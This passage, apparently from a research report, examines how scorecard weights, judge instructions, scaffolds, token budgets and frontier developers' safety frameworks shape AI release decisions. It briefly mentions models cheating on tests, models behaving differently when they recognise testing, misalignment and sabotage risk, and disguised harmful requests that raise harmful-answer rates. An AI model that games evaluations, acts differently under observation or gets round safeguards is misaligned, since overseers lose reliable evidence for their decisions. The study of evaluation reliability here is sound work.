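| Claude Fable 5 | 52.0 | 62.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.5 | 58.7 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 44.0 | 55.2 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 22.6 | 38.7 | 47.1 |
| Models that pass | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The number of models that pass ranges from one to six depending on the weights. The paper fairly describes the ranking as "essentially stable", since only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swap places, under the reliability-heavy weights. A rank correlation doesn't reflect the change in how many models pass, because the new weights raise or lower every model's score together.

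The paper leaves the benchmark's own pass rates out of this comparison because the pass marks were set for the original weights. That is a reasonable objection to keeping the pass mark at 60. If the pass mark moved by the same amount as the average score, to about 66 under the reliability-heavy weights and 48 under business only, the same three models would pass every time. The result therefore depends more on whether the pass mark moves with the weights than on the new weights themselves.

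As with the hospital ratings, though, a safety threshold shouldn't depend on how rivals score. Lau and colleagues set their threshold using outside judgments. Bankers made 172 assessments of the models' work, and the researchers looked for the score that best predicted whether a banker would find the work acceptable, settling on 80 percent. A developer could repeat this after changing the weights, but it would need comparable judgments about which models are safe enough, and those are much harder to get.

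Changing the weights can also move image-safety methods across a pass mark. With Alam and colleagues' original weights, six of the eleven methods score above 0.80 after retraining on general images. If robustness gets three times the weight of each other criterion, and the weights are rescaled to keep the score an average, only two do, although rho is still 0.991. With a pass mark of 0.70, the same six methods would pass under both sets of weights, so the effect again depends on where the scores lie relative to the pass mark.

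Separately from their weight tests, Lau and colleagues compare two pass rules on the same kind of output. GPT-5.4 passes 16 percent of tasks when a pass requires a weighted score above 80 percent, but only 2 percent when it requires satisfying every item that bankers marked critical. Most of the work that passed on its weighted score must therefore have failed at least one critical item. The second rule is a veto, and it affected the pass rate far more than any of the new weights affected the ranking.

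Some scorecards for AI agents combine a score with vetoes. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a weighted geometric mean, but caps the result below the pass mark if an agent breaks a release-blocking rule or lacks required evidence. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) uses different weights for users who care most about cost, risk or service levels, and blocks any version that violates policy, regardless of its score.

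When a scorecard has minimum requirements that can override the weighted score, the weights may rarely affect the result. *AgentStripes* (2026) gives AI agents a maturity level based on a weighted score and several minimum requirements. The safety requirement determined the level of 20 agents, and the score determined the level of one. Relaxing the safety requirement by one rating point changed the levels of 13 agents.

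Dropping a criterion can still change a release decision under a veto rule. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release check that sets minimum standards on five criteria for an AI application. Without the evidence coverage criterion, the check would have approved two versions that were failing severely. This is direct evidence about release decisions, but it comes from one application and concerns ordinary software quality more than catastrophic risk.

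Benchmark designers still tend to treat a stable ranking as sufficient. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of robots and other physical agents, weights its four main scores equally and leaves testing other weights to future work. It suggests trying at least three sets of weights, and calls the choice "non-critical" if the rankings hold. That is true for someone picking the best system, but the choice can still matter to a developer with a fixed pass mark, because different weights can move a system's score across that mark without changing the rankings.

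*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends publishing the weights before testing and trying plausible alternative weights afterwards. A developer doing this for a release decision would also need to say in advance whether the threshold would change with the weights, and report which alternative weights would turn a pass into a fail.

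## How far the scores move when the testing changes

The benchmark studies above changed the weights and kept every test result fixed. Testers can also keep the weights fixed and run or mark the tests differently. In a weighted average, a change in one criterion score moves the composite by

change in composite = weight × change in score.

The five-criterion example has a decision margin of 3 points under equal weights, so a single score has to fall by more than 15 points to stop the release. In several experiments, scores changed by more than that even though the model stayed the same.

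### The same answers marked differently

Many safety benchmarks send a model harmful requests and have a second AI model, called the judge, mark each answer as harmful or safe. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much the result depends on the judge's instructions. Six models each answered once every request in HarmBench, a standard set of 400. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then marked the same answers under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm the same way but differed in their wording, in whether the judge assessed an answer claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they cast the judge as an expert.

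The share of DeepSeek V3's answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, depending on the instructions. If this were the safeguards criterion in the example, the 24.2-point difference would move the composite by 4.8 points, more than the margin. Most of the effect came from wording, as instructions with the same structure and kind of persona still gave results up to 20.1 points apart. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, so a developer can't assume that its own model will be affected as much or as little as another.

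The rankings changed less than the scores. Kendall's tau between the rankings from different instructions averaged 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models swapped places. The swaps were mostly among middle-ranked models, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek V3 came last under all 12 sets of instructions, but if a developer required a harmful-answer rate of 25 percent or less, it would pass under six of them.

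Copyright requests caused most of the movement. Their harmful-answer rate varied by 39.6 points, and they make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they alone could move the overall rate by almost 10 points. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points, which moves the overall rate by about 0.6. This is somewhat reassuring for a scorecard about catastrophic risks, but the average rate for those requests was just 5.5 percent, so a developer with a 5 percent limit could still get a pass or a fail depending on the instructions. Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions were most accurate.

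Changing the whole scoring method has a larger effect. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split five benchmarks into requests and scorers (the judge model with its instructions, scale and cut-off). They tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of request set and scorer. Each model answered each request once, and all five scorers marked that answer.

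The share of answers marked unsafe had a typical standard deviation of 15.5 points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the requests changed. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small. The evidence is stronger for differences between particular scorers. On the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's requests, its own scorer marked 97 percent of answers unsafe, while the other four scorers marked between 12 and 45 percent of the same answers unsafe. On a scale where higher means safer, the average model would score 3 with one scorer and 88 with another, so a release threshold chosen for one scorer has no clear meaning for another.

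Here too, the models at the extremes mostly kept their places, while a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine rank positions. The benchmarks agreed more on some types of harm than others: their rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud and 0.78 for malware, but only 0.29 for privacy. Scorers disagreed most about borderline answers, such as when a model explained how data breaches expose people's information but gave no usable instructions.

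Researchers also have to decide how to score ambiguous answers. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small models with judges that gave 0 for a harmful answer, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 1 for a safe one. They then recalculated the results from the same answers and judgments, with ambiguous answers worth 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, or left out. On HarmBench, a model's rank varied by an average of 7.4 places in one comparison of 16 models. On Simple Safety Tests, which uses short and obviously unsafe requests, the average was 0.75 places.

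The difference comes from how many answers were ambiguous, 55 percent on HarmBench and 6 percent on Simple Safety Tests. The published HarmBench counts imply the following average scores for the 16 models:

| Treatment of ambiguous answers | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Count as harmful | 38 |
| Half credit | 66 |
| Leave out | 85 |
| Count as safe | 93 |

Larger models give far fewer ambiguous answers, so a frontier developer should expect a smaller effect. Many of the ambiguous answers seem to have come from models that couldn't write a coherent reply, and counting those answers as safe gives a model a higher safety score for being incapable.

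### Different formats and set-ups

A model's answers can also change with the format of the question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Models scored 4.8 points higher on a bias test when the questions were open-ended, and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Part of the gap may come from the marking, because an AI judge marked the open-ended answers while a program extracted the multiple-choice ones.

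The main experiment scored 60,112 evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks. It varied the scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools or divide up a task. Two of the three scaffolds lowered average safety by less than a point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points because it split up the questions and usually dropped the answer options. But on the sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer deciding on one model can't rely on an average that combines such different changes.

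Gringras argues against basing a release decision on a single composite. The composite's reliability was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is so wide because four benchmarks and six models are too few to tell whether the composite is reliable. A low figure would also matter less for a scorecard of separate hazards, since those needn't rise and fall together. The changes in individual models' scores are stronger evidence for Gringras's argument, because they are large enough to reverse a close decision.

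### Trying harder to find out what a model can do

The results of dangerous-capability tests also depend on how much help the model gets. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, argues that a claim about capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" unless it comes with a description of how the capability was elicited.

Testers can help a model by writing a better prompt, which can explain what a good answer needs or get the model to check its work. They can also give it tools to run code or search the web when it would otherwise have to answer from memory. Fine-tuning (further training) can remove refusals or strengthen the skill the test measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that lists these methods and says the effort put into them should match the resources of the attackers the developer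 is worried about.

More attempts help too. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The extra attempts matter most when an attacker can recognise a success. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows when an attempt has worked, but a novice with five protocols for growing a virus may not know which one is right.

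In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much feedback improves models' scores. They let six models submit answers repeatedly to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Success rose by 25.2 points between the first submission and the last when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they weren't.

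The same researchers raised the computing budget, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising it from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on 12 problems from FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. Both gains varied widely between models. On two software engineering benchmarks and a medical one, exceeding the usual budget added 0.3 to 1.3 points.

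The size of such gains depends on the starting token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25 percent on the same software benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found hardly any gain because they started from the largest budgets in common use, 7 to 16 million tokens.

Some of the clearest effects come from giving models more tokens in cyber tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so many attackers could afford them. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 percent on simulated networks between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The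 person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get these gains.

AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work. One recent model's cyber time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when it was given 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. The effect on a scorecard depends on the scale. Suppose a developer gave 100 points for a horizon of 15 minutes and zero for 16 hours. The score would drop by 21 points if the developer took off equal points for each added hour, and by 43 if it took off equal points for each doubling. With a weight of 0.20, either drop would be enough to stop the release in the example.

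Scaffolds can matter as much as computing budgets. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on a set of general assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate differed by 28 points between the best and worst scaffolds, after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. One scaffold had different tools, so scaffold design may not explain the whole difference. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the most capable Claude model gained the most from a better one on the harder tasks. Starace also cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of software problems with light capability elicitation and 62.2 percent with more.

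More elaborate testing doesn't always raise a model's score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's standard scaffolds with specialised coding scaffolds from the models' developers. The specialised scaffolds made no significant difference to the time horizon of either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed its result. This is decent evidence that METR's simpler scaffolds weren't lowering these two models' scores much on software tasks.

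The next table treats each gain as if it came from a dangerous-capability test with a weight of 0.20.

| Test | Change in testing | Rise in success rate (points) | Fall in composite (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 to 30 million tokens | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 to 10 million tokens | 11.7 | 2.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | 11.9 | 2.4 |
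| GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 | Worst to best scaffold | 28 | 5.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Light to heavy capability elicitation | 29.2 | 5.8 |

Only the last two would stop the release on their own. None of these comparisons isolates fine-tuning, so they don't show how much more an attacker could do by retraining the model.

In the example, the biology score of 45 could mean that the model solved 55 percent of the tasks. Suppose the testers then give it better tools and a larger budget, and it solves 75 percent. The biology score drops to 25, the composite under equal weights drops from 68 to 64, and the developer holds back the model even though neither the model nor the weights have changed.

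The lower score also changes how much the weights matter. If all weight sets are equally likely, the share that give "hold" rises from 29.6 to 48.9 percent, so people with no agreed weights would now be almost evenly split. But if they agree on the order used earlier, with biology first and manipulation last, every set of weights in that order gives "hold". The decision is still fragile under equal weights, because moving less than 0.02 of the weight from biology to manipulation would bring the composite back to 65. Someone who wanted the release could therefore undo the result of the stronger testing with a change that hardly anyone would notice.

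A veto makes the decision depend even more on the testing. Biology has a weight of 0.20, so the 20-point error moves the weighted average by only 4 points, but a veto applies to the biology score itself. If scores below 40 in biology triggered a veto, the model would pass that check after the weaker testing and fail it after the stronger testing, whatever the weights.

### Why weak testing makes models look safer

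A success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only show that the testers didn't give it enough help. If attackers can choose among several methods, the relevant success rate is the highest that any of them achieves:

success rate for attackers = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₘ),

where each p is the rate with one method. Testers who try only some of the methods can match this maximum or fall short of it, but they can't exceed it except through random error or a faulty test. Weak testing therefore tends to make the safety score too high.

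Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in outside tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed to complete one on industrial control systems within the token limit. Its results were still improving at that limit, and the card describes them as lower bounds. The model may therefore have failed because it lacked the skill or because it ran out of tokens.

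Safeguard tests have the same bias, because testers can try only some of the ways to disguise a harmful request. In Kim, An and colleagues' *KSAFE-MM* (2026), one model gave harmful answers to 13.4 percent of plainly worded requests. When the researchers disguised the requests in ten ways, the rate ranged from 31.0 to 74.2 percent. A developer that tested only plain requests would give the model a safeguards score of about 87, while one that used the most effective disguise would give it about 26.

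Some errors overstate a model's ability instead. A model may have seen the answers during training or find a way to cheat, which is why METR checks its runs for cheating. Testing can also be more generous than real conditions. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and gave credit if any was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. An attacker who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one would do worse than the headline results suggest.

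A developer that keeps its testing method fixed will probably understate danger more with each new model. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing. Among models released over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If a developer clears a new model because it scores about the same as an older one on a small token budget, it could miss a gap that appears only on a larger budget.

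Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which adds a doubt that no choice of weights can remove.

### When score error outweighs disagreement about weights

The two kinds of uncertainty can be compared directly. Suppose each of n weights varies around an equal share with standard deviation s, in the same way for every criterion. If the criterion scores have a standard deviation of σ, the uncertainty about weights gives the composite a standard deviation of

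n × s × σ / √(n − 1).

If the weights are fixed and equal, and each score has an independent error with standard deviation e, the composite's standard deviation is

e / √n.

The example's five scores have a standard deviation of 14.4. If each weight is uncertain by 0.05, the composite varies by about 1.8 points. Independent errors of 4 points on each score would have the same effect. If people can't agree on weights at all and every set is equally likely, the composite varies by 5.9 points. The score errors would have to reach about 13 points to match this.

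Score error matters more, relative to uncertainty in the weights, when people roughly agree on the weights or when the model does about equally well on every criterion. If the five scores had a standard deviation of only 5, an uncertainty of 0.05 in the weights would move the composite by about 0.6 points, while the effect of the score errors would be unchanged.

These formulas understate the damage from weak testing because they assume that errors on different criteria partly cancel. An error that all the criteria share doesn't shrink when more criteria are added. If all four danger scores in the example are too high by the same amount, the composite is too high by 80 percent of that amount, because those criteria hold 80 percent of the weight. An error of 3.75 points on each would account for the entire margin. The average gain from a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam was about three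 times that.

A developer with a limited testing budget should start with the criteria where the weight multiplied by the plausible error is largest. If biology has a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.20, a 20-point error in its score moves the composite by 7 points instead of 4, so increasing the weight is also a reason to test biology more thoroughly.

The developer can also estimate how much stronger the testing would have to be to reverse the decision. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. If each doubling added 5 points on the biology tests in the example, three doublings would add the 15 points that separate the model from the threshold. The developer would then need to know whether an attacker could use eight times as many tokens as the tests did.

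## How frontier developers' release frameworks combine their evidence

Four leading developers have published rules for how test results affect a release: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. All four assess each area of risk separately, and people make the final decision without a formula.

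| Developer | Risk areas with thresholds | How the areas combine | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | Safeguards must be sufficient in every area where the model reaches a "High" level | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI, automated research | Staff assess each threat, then the overall risk, then whether the benefits justify it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy |
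| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | The remaining risk must be acceptable for every level the model reaches | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | Cyber, chemistry and biology, loss of control | Any one threat scenario can raise the rating of the whole model | The Chief AI Officer |

Anthropic's policy is version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still the latest version Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December. Google DeepMind's is version 3.1, from April 2026, and Meta's is version 2.

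OpenAI has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, although OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach. The new document also serves as the company's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. To decide whether a risk is acceptable under this framework, OpenAI compares the model with three capability tiers in each of three risk areas, allows a safety margin, and records why it accepts the remaining risk. For biological and cyber risk, the top two tiers closely follow the High and Critical levels in the older framework.

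### No weights between risk areas

OpenAI came closest to a scorecard in its first framework (OpenAI, 2023), which used the ratings low, medium, high and critical. In 2025 it dropped low and medium because they had played no part in its decisions. It also stopped re-running the capability tests on the protected model to measure its safeguards. Although OpenAI now describes that approach as flawed, it combined capability and safeguards in one measurement. OpenAI's staff now describe the two in separate reports, and people judge whether the safeguards make up for the capability.

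The common pattern, which METR also found in most of the twelve policies it compared, is roughly

release only if rᵢ ≤ aᵢ for every risk area i,

where rᵢ is the risk that remains in an area after safeguards and aᵢ is the most the developer will accept there. There are no weights in this rule, and a very low cyber risk can't make up for a high biological one.

In the five-criterion example, suppose the developer requires strong safeguards for any danger area that scores below 50. Only biology, at 45, falls below that cut-off, so the decision depends on whether a safeguards score of 70 is enough for a model with that biology score. The manipulation score of 85 kept the plain average above 65, but under this rule neither that score nor its weight affects the decision. If the developer had set the cut-off at 40, no area would have required strong safeguards, and the model would have passed however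 weak its safeguards were.

The areas aren't completely separate. If a model reaches High in any area, OpenAI may also require a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, depending on how well the model can work without human direction. Autonomy matters more in a model that can also carry out cyberattacks, and this rule reflects that better than an average would.

Separate limits don't cap the total risk, though. If a developer accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in each of four independent areas, it accepts about a 3.9 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Anthropic's overall risk assessment could account for this, but its policy gives no formula for combining the separate threats.

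### Which areas count, and where the cut-offs are

A risk area without a threshold has a weight close to zero, and developers disagree about which areas need one. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Its newer framework lists manipulation, but without tiers, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. Anthropic and Meta have no threshold for it, though Meta covers large-scale scams under cybersecurity. A highly manipulative model could therefore face a formal threshold at Google DeepMind but not at the other three companies.

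Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks, yet Johnson reported that hacking was the reason for the company's six-week delay in November 2026. The policy allowed this, since Anthropic (2026) had already said it can pause whenever it thinks appropriate. But the delay means that a concern with no published threshold determined the timing of a release.

Where a threshold does exist, its position has much the same effect as a weight. A developer that sets a strict limit for biology and a loose one for cyber has decided that biology matters more, even if nobody has compared the two directly. Outsiders can't easily make the comparison because the thresholds describe abilities. In biology, OpenAI's High level means that a model can give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. In AI self-improvement, it means that a model has the same effect as giving every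 OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework doesn't show whether OpenAI considers these equally dangerous.

Limits on harm can also imply an exchange rate between casualties and money. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Read as trade-offs, the first pair of limits equates one casualty with very roughly $100 million, and the second equates one death with $20 million. OpenAI uses these figures only to define which risks it covers, not to value lives, but anyone who sets limits on both deaths and damage also sets a ratio between them.

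### Many tests in one area

Developers run several tests in each risk area and have to combine the results into one conclusion. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that it sets in advance. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the capability level, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. OpenAI calls the conclusion a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

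The framework has no rule for conflicting test results. Suppose a model crosses the indicative thresholds on two of five biology tests. It has reached High if one crossing is enough, but not if a majority is required. The group might also trust one test more than the other four. Any of these choices could be sensible, and each amounts to a different set of weights.

OpenAI also treats some tests as informative in only one direction. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it and leads to more investigation. A weighted average can't represent this difference because it gives a test the same weight whether the result is good or bad. Judgment has the advantage of allowing for the difference, but it makes the weights harder for outsiders to work out.

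Release decisions can depend heavily on the standard of proof. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and gave no scores. If OpenAI had instead required evidence that Astra was at the Critical level, it might have found the evidence insufficient. A single alarming result has much more influence when a developer has to rule the capability out.

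Deciding on the consequences also took judgment. The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements, but it did not announce a halt to all development. That may be consistent with the framework, since "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached" and the new controls may have been strong enough, but the announcement doesn't give enough detail to tell.

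Google DeepMind designs its "alert thresholds" so that a model reaches them before it reaches a dangerous level. They can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the dangerous level. If they decide it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may update the threshold. That's reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but a developer that moves a cut-off after seeing the result can get the answer it wants, just as it could by choosing the weights after seeing the result.

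### Meta's numerical rules

Meta gives more numbers than the other three. Its first cyber tests are simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. Meta measures the chance that the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the result is below 75 percent in every category of challenge, Meta concludes that the cyber risk from such attacks is moderate or lower. If it is 75 percent or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high risk and tests it on realistic attacks. For example, one fully successful attack on a realistic corporate network, without setting off any alarms, would confirm the high rating.

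The rule works like a veto across categories, so Meta doesn't need to weight them. Within a category, however, the 75 percent is presumably an average, and whether a model reaches it depends on which challenges are included. A model that solves 16 of 20 scores 80 percent and goes on to harder tests. Adding four challenges that it can't solve would lower the score to 67 percent and end the testing there.

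How Meta divides the challenges into categories also affects the result. A model that scores 90 percent in one category and 50 percent in another moves on to the realistic attacks. If Meta merged the two categories, with equal numbers of challenges from each, the model would score 70 percent and would not move on, even though no stated weight had changed.

The number of attempts is another hidden setting. If all the challenges are equally hard for the model, it needs a success rate of only about 13 percent per attempt to solve 75 percent of them within ten attempts. With five attempts, it would need about 24 percent. Meta's choice of ten is therefore fairly cautious, and an outsider who saw only the 75 percent figure would think the rule much more lenient than it is.

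Meta also gives an example of a numerical standard for safeguards. Its conditions for accepting the risk include safe responses to at least 80 percent of requests on BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses to help with biological weapons, and to at least 40 percent "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical set. Kim and colleagues' results show why the second threshold is useful, since the model they studied would have met only the first, judging by its answers to a different set of requests.

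The wording doesn't specify whether Meta pools results across attacks or requires a model to meet the standard against each one. Suppose a model gives safe responses to 70, 60 and 20 percent of requests under three kinds of attack. The average is 50 percent, so the model passes if Meta pools the results but fails if it has to meet the standard for every attack. The stricter reading makes more sense for safety because an attacker would choose the third method, but no one can check the decision until the developer states which reading it uses.

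These figures are minimums, and meeting them doesn't guarantee release. For a model with a high biological risk, Meta also wants strong additional evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It may raise the standards for more capable models.

### Arguments built from likelihoods

Anthropic relies less on fixed tests. Its policy calls for a "strong argument" that a risk is low, because Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether the pace of progress in aggregate capabilities has doubled, and determining that requires some composite measure. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".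 It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, shows how such an argument fits together. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support the claim:

- experience with earlier models, which makes it "unlikely"
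- experience with training processes that researchers designed to produce bad behaviour, which makes it "somewhat unlikely"
- the training of the models in question, which also makes it "somewhat unlikely"
- an assessment of those models' behaviour, which makes it "unlikely"

How far four moderate reassurances add up to a strong one depends on how much they overlap. As an illustration, suppose that someone begins with even odds, that "unlikely" means a 20 percent chance on that evidence alone, and that "somewhat unlikely" means 30 percent. If the four lines are independent, their odds multiply:

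0.25 × 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.25 ≈ 0.011,

or a chance of about 1 percent. If all four really reflect the same underlying fact, such as the absence of any visible disaster so far, the chance stays near 20 percent. This is the double-counting problem from benchmark averages in another form. Two readers could accept all four lines of evidence and still disagree about the conclusion by a factor of nearly 20.

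Written claims have an advantage over a bare score because a critic can challenge one claim, or how the claims combine, and ask how that affects the conclusion.

### When safeguards are good enough

Developers do most of the important weighing for a dangerous model when they compare its capabilities with its safeguards. OpenAI asks its advisory group to consider how capable the model is, what harm it could do, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. For misuse, OpenAI requires at least one adequate defence against every plausible known route to severe harm, such as a model that reliably refuses, monitoring that catches the user in time, or access limited to people OpenAI trusts.

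This structure requires a defence for each route, since a good defence against one doesn't help with another. Within a route, the group can rely on a single strong defence or on several partial ones, and has to decide what "sufficiently" means. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards "generally don't say anything about level of assurance". Without a required level, the company could meet its commitment with very different amounts of evidence.

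Any consistent answer to this question implies a weight. Suppose a developer would accept a safeguards score of 70 for a model that scores 45 on biology, but would demand 80 if the biology score fell to 25. A 10-point gain in safeguards then makes up for a 20-point drop in biology, so biology would have half the weight of safeguards in a weighted average. The developer may never have thought about the decision in those terms, and someone there might object to the ratio if they saw it.

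Google DeepMind (2025) promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", and its current framework sets out when a risk is acceptable. A model that reaches none of the danger levels passes automatically. If a model reaches one, staff can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Google DeepMind doesn't rank these factors, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

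Two reviewers could agree on every fact about a model and still reach opposite conclusions because they weight those facts differently, and more testing wouldn't resolve their disagreement. If the safeguards are mediocre but the first release would go to only a few thousand users, one reviewer may think the small scale makes up for the weak safeguards. Another may point out that a single user is enough for a biological attack.

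### Competitors and benefits

Under Google DeepMind's approach, a release adds less risk if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public. A competitor's release could therefore make a previously unacceptable model acceptable, even if the model and its safeguards haven't changed. There's a sound argument for this, because holding back a model does little good if attackers can use another one. But if every developer reasons this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

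OpenAI limits how much competitors' behaviour can affect its decisions. It will relax its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it has rigorously confirmed the competitor's release and judges that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic lets reasoning about competitors play a major role only if its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, explicitly approve the risk report. These conditions make it harder to quietly give competitors' behaviour a large weight, though they don't set what that weight should be.

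Anthropic goes furthest in weighing risks against benefits. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Since version 3, from February 2026, it has committed instead to explaining whether its models' benefits justify their risks. Anthropic says it made this change because the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development if careful ones stopped while others continued.

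A threshold for risk alone needs no view about benefits. Under the new approach, the company goes ahead if

B > λR,

where B is the expected benefit, R is the expected harm, and λ is how much a unit of harm counts compared with a unit of benefit. If the company estimates the benefit at 100 and the harm at 40, release looks justified unless harm deserves more than 2.5 times the weight of benefit. Many people would give catastrophic harm far more weight than that, and the people who might suffer it aren't necessarily the ones who gain. Anthropic's policy contains no value for λ, and the company that makes the judgment also earns money from the release.

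Google DeepMind allows a similar trade-off for security. It can accept less than its recommended protection against theft if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) outweigh the risks. It also recommends less security for cyber capabilities than it otherwise might, partly to avoid hindering innovation. In both cases a benefit offsets a risk, but neither is a weighted criterion.

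### Explicit weights or overall judgment

The strongest reason to publish weights is that other people can then test the decision. They can recalculate the score, replace a weight they disagree with and see whether the model still passes. Published weights also make it harder to treat two similar models differently without explaining why. Some evidence also suggests that formulas combine information better than people do. In the study of graduate students that Dawes described, equal weights predicted grades much better than people's overall predictions did.

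That evidence is about predictions that someone can check, so it doesn't cover the trade-off between biological and cyber risk. Formulas may still help with narrower questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether a set of automated tests predicts how much a model helps novices in a laboratory.

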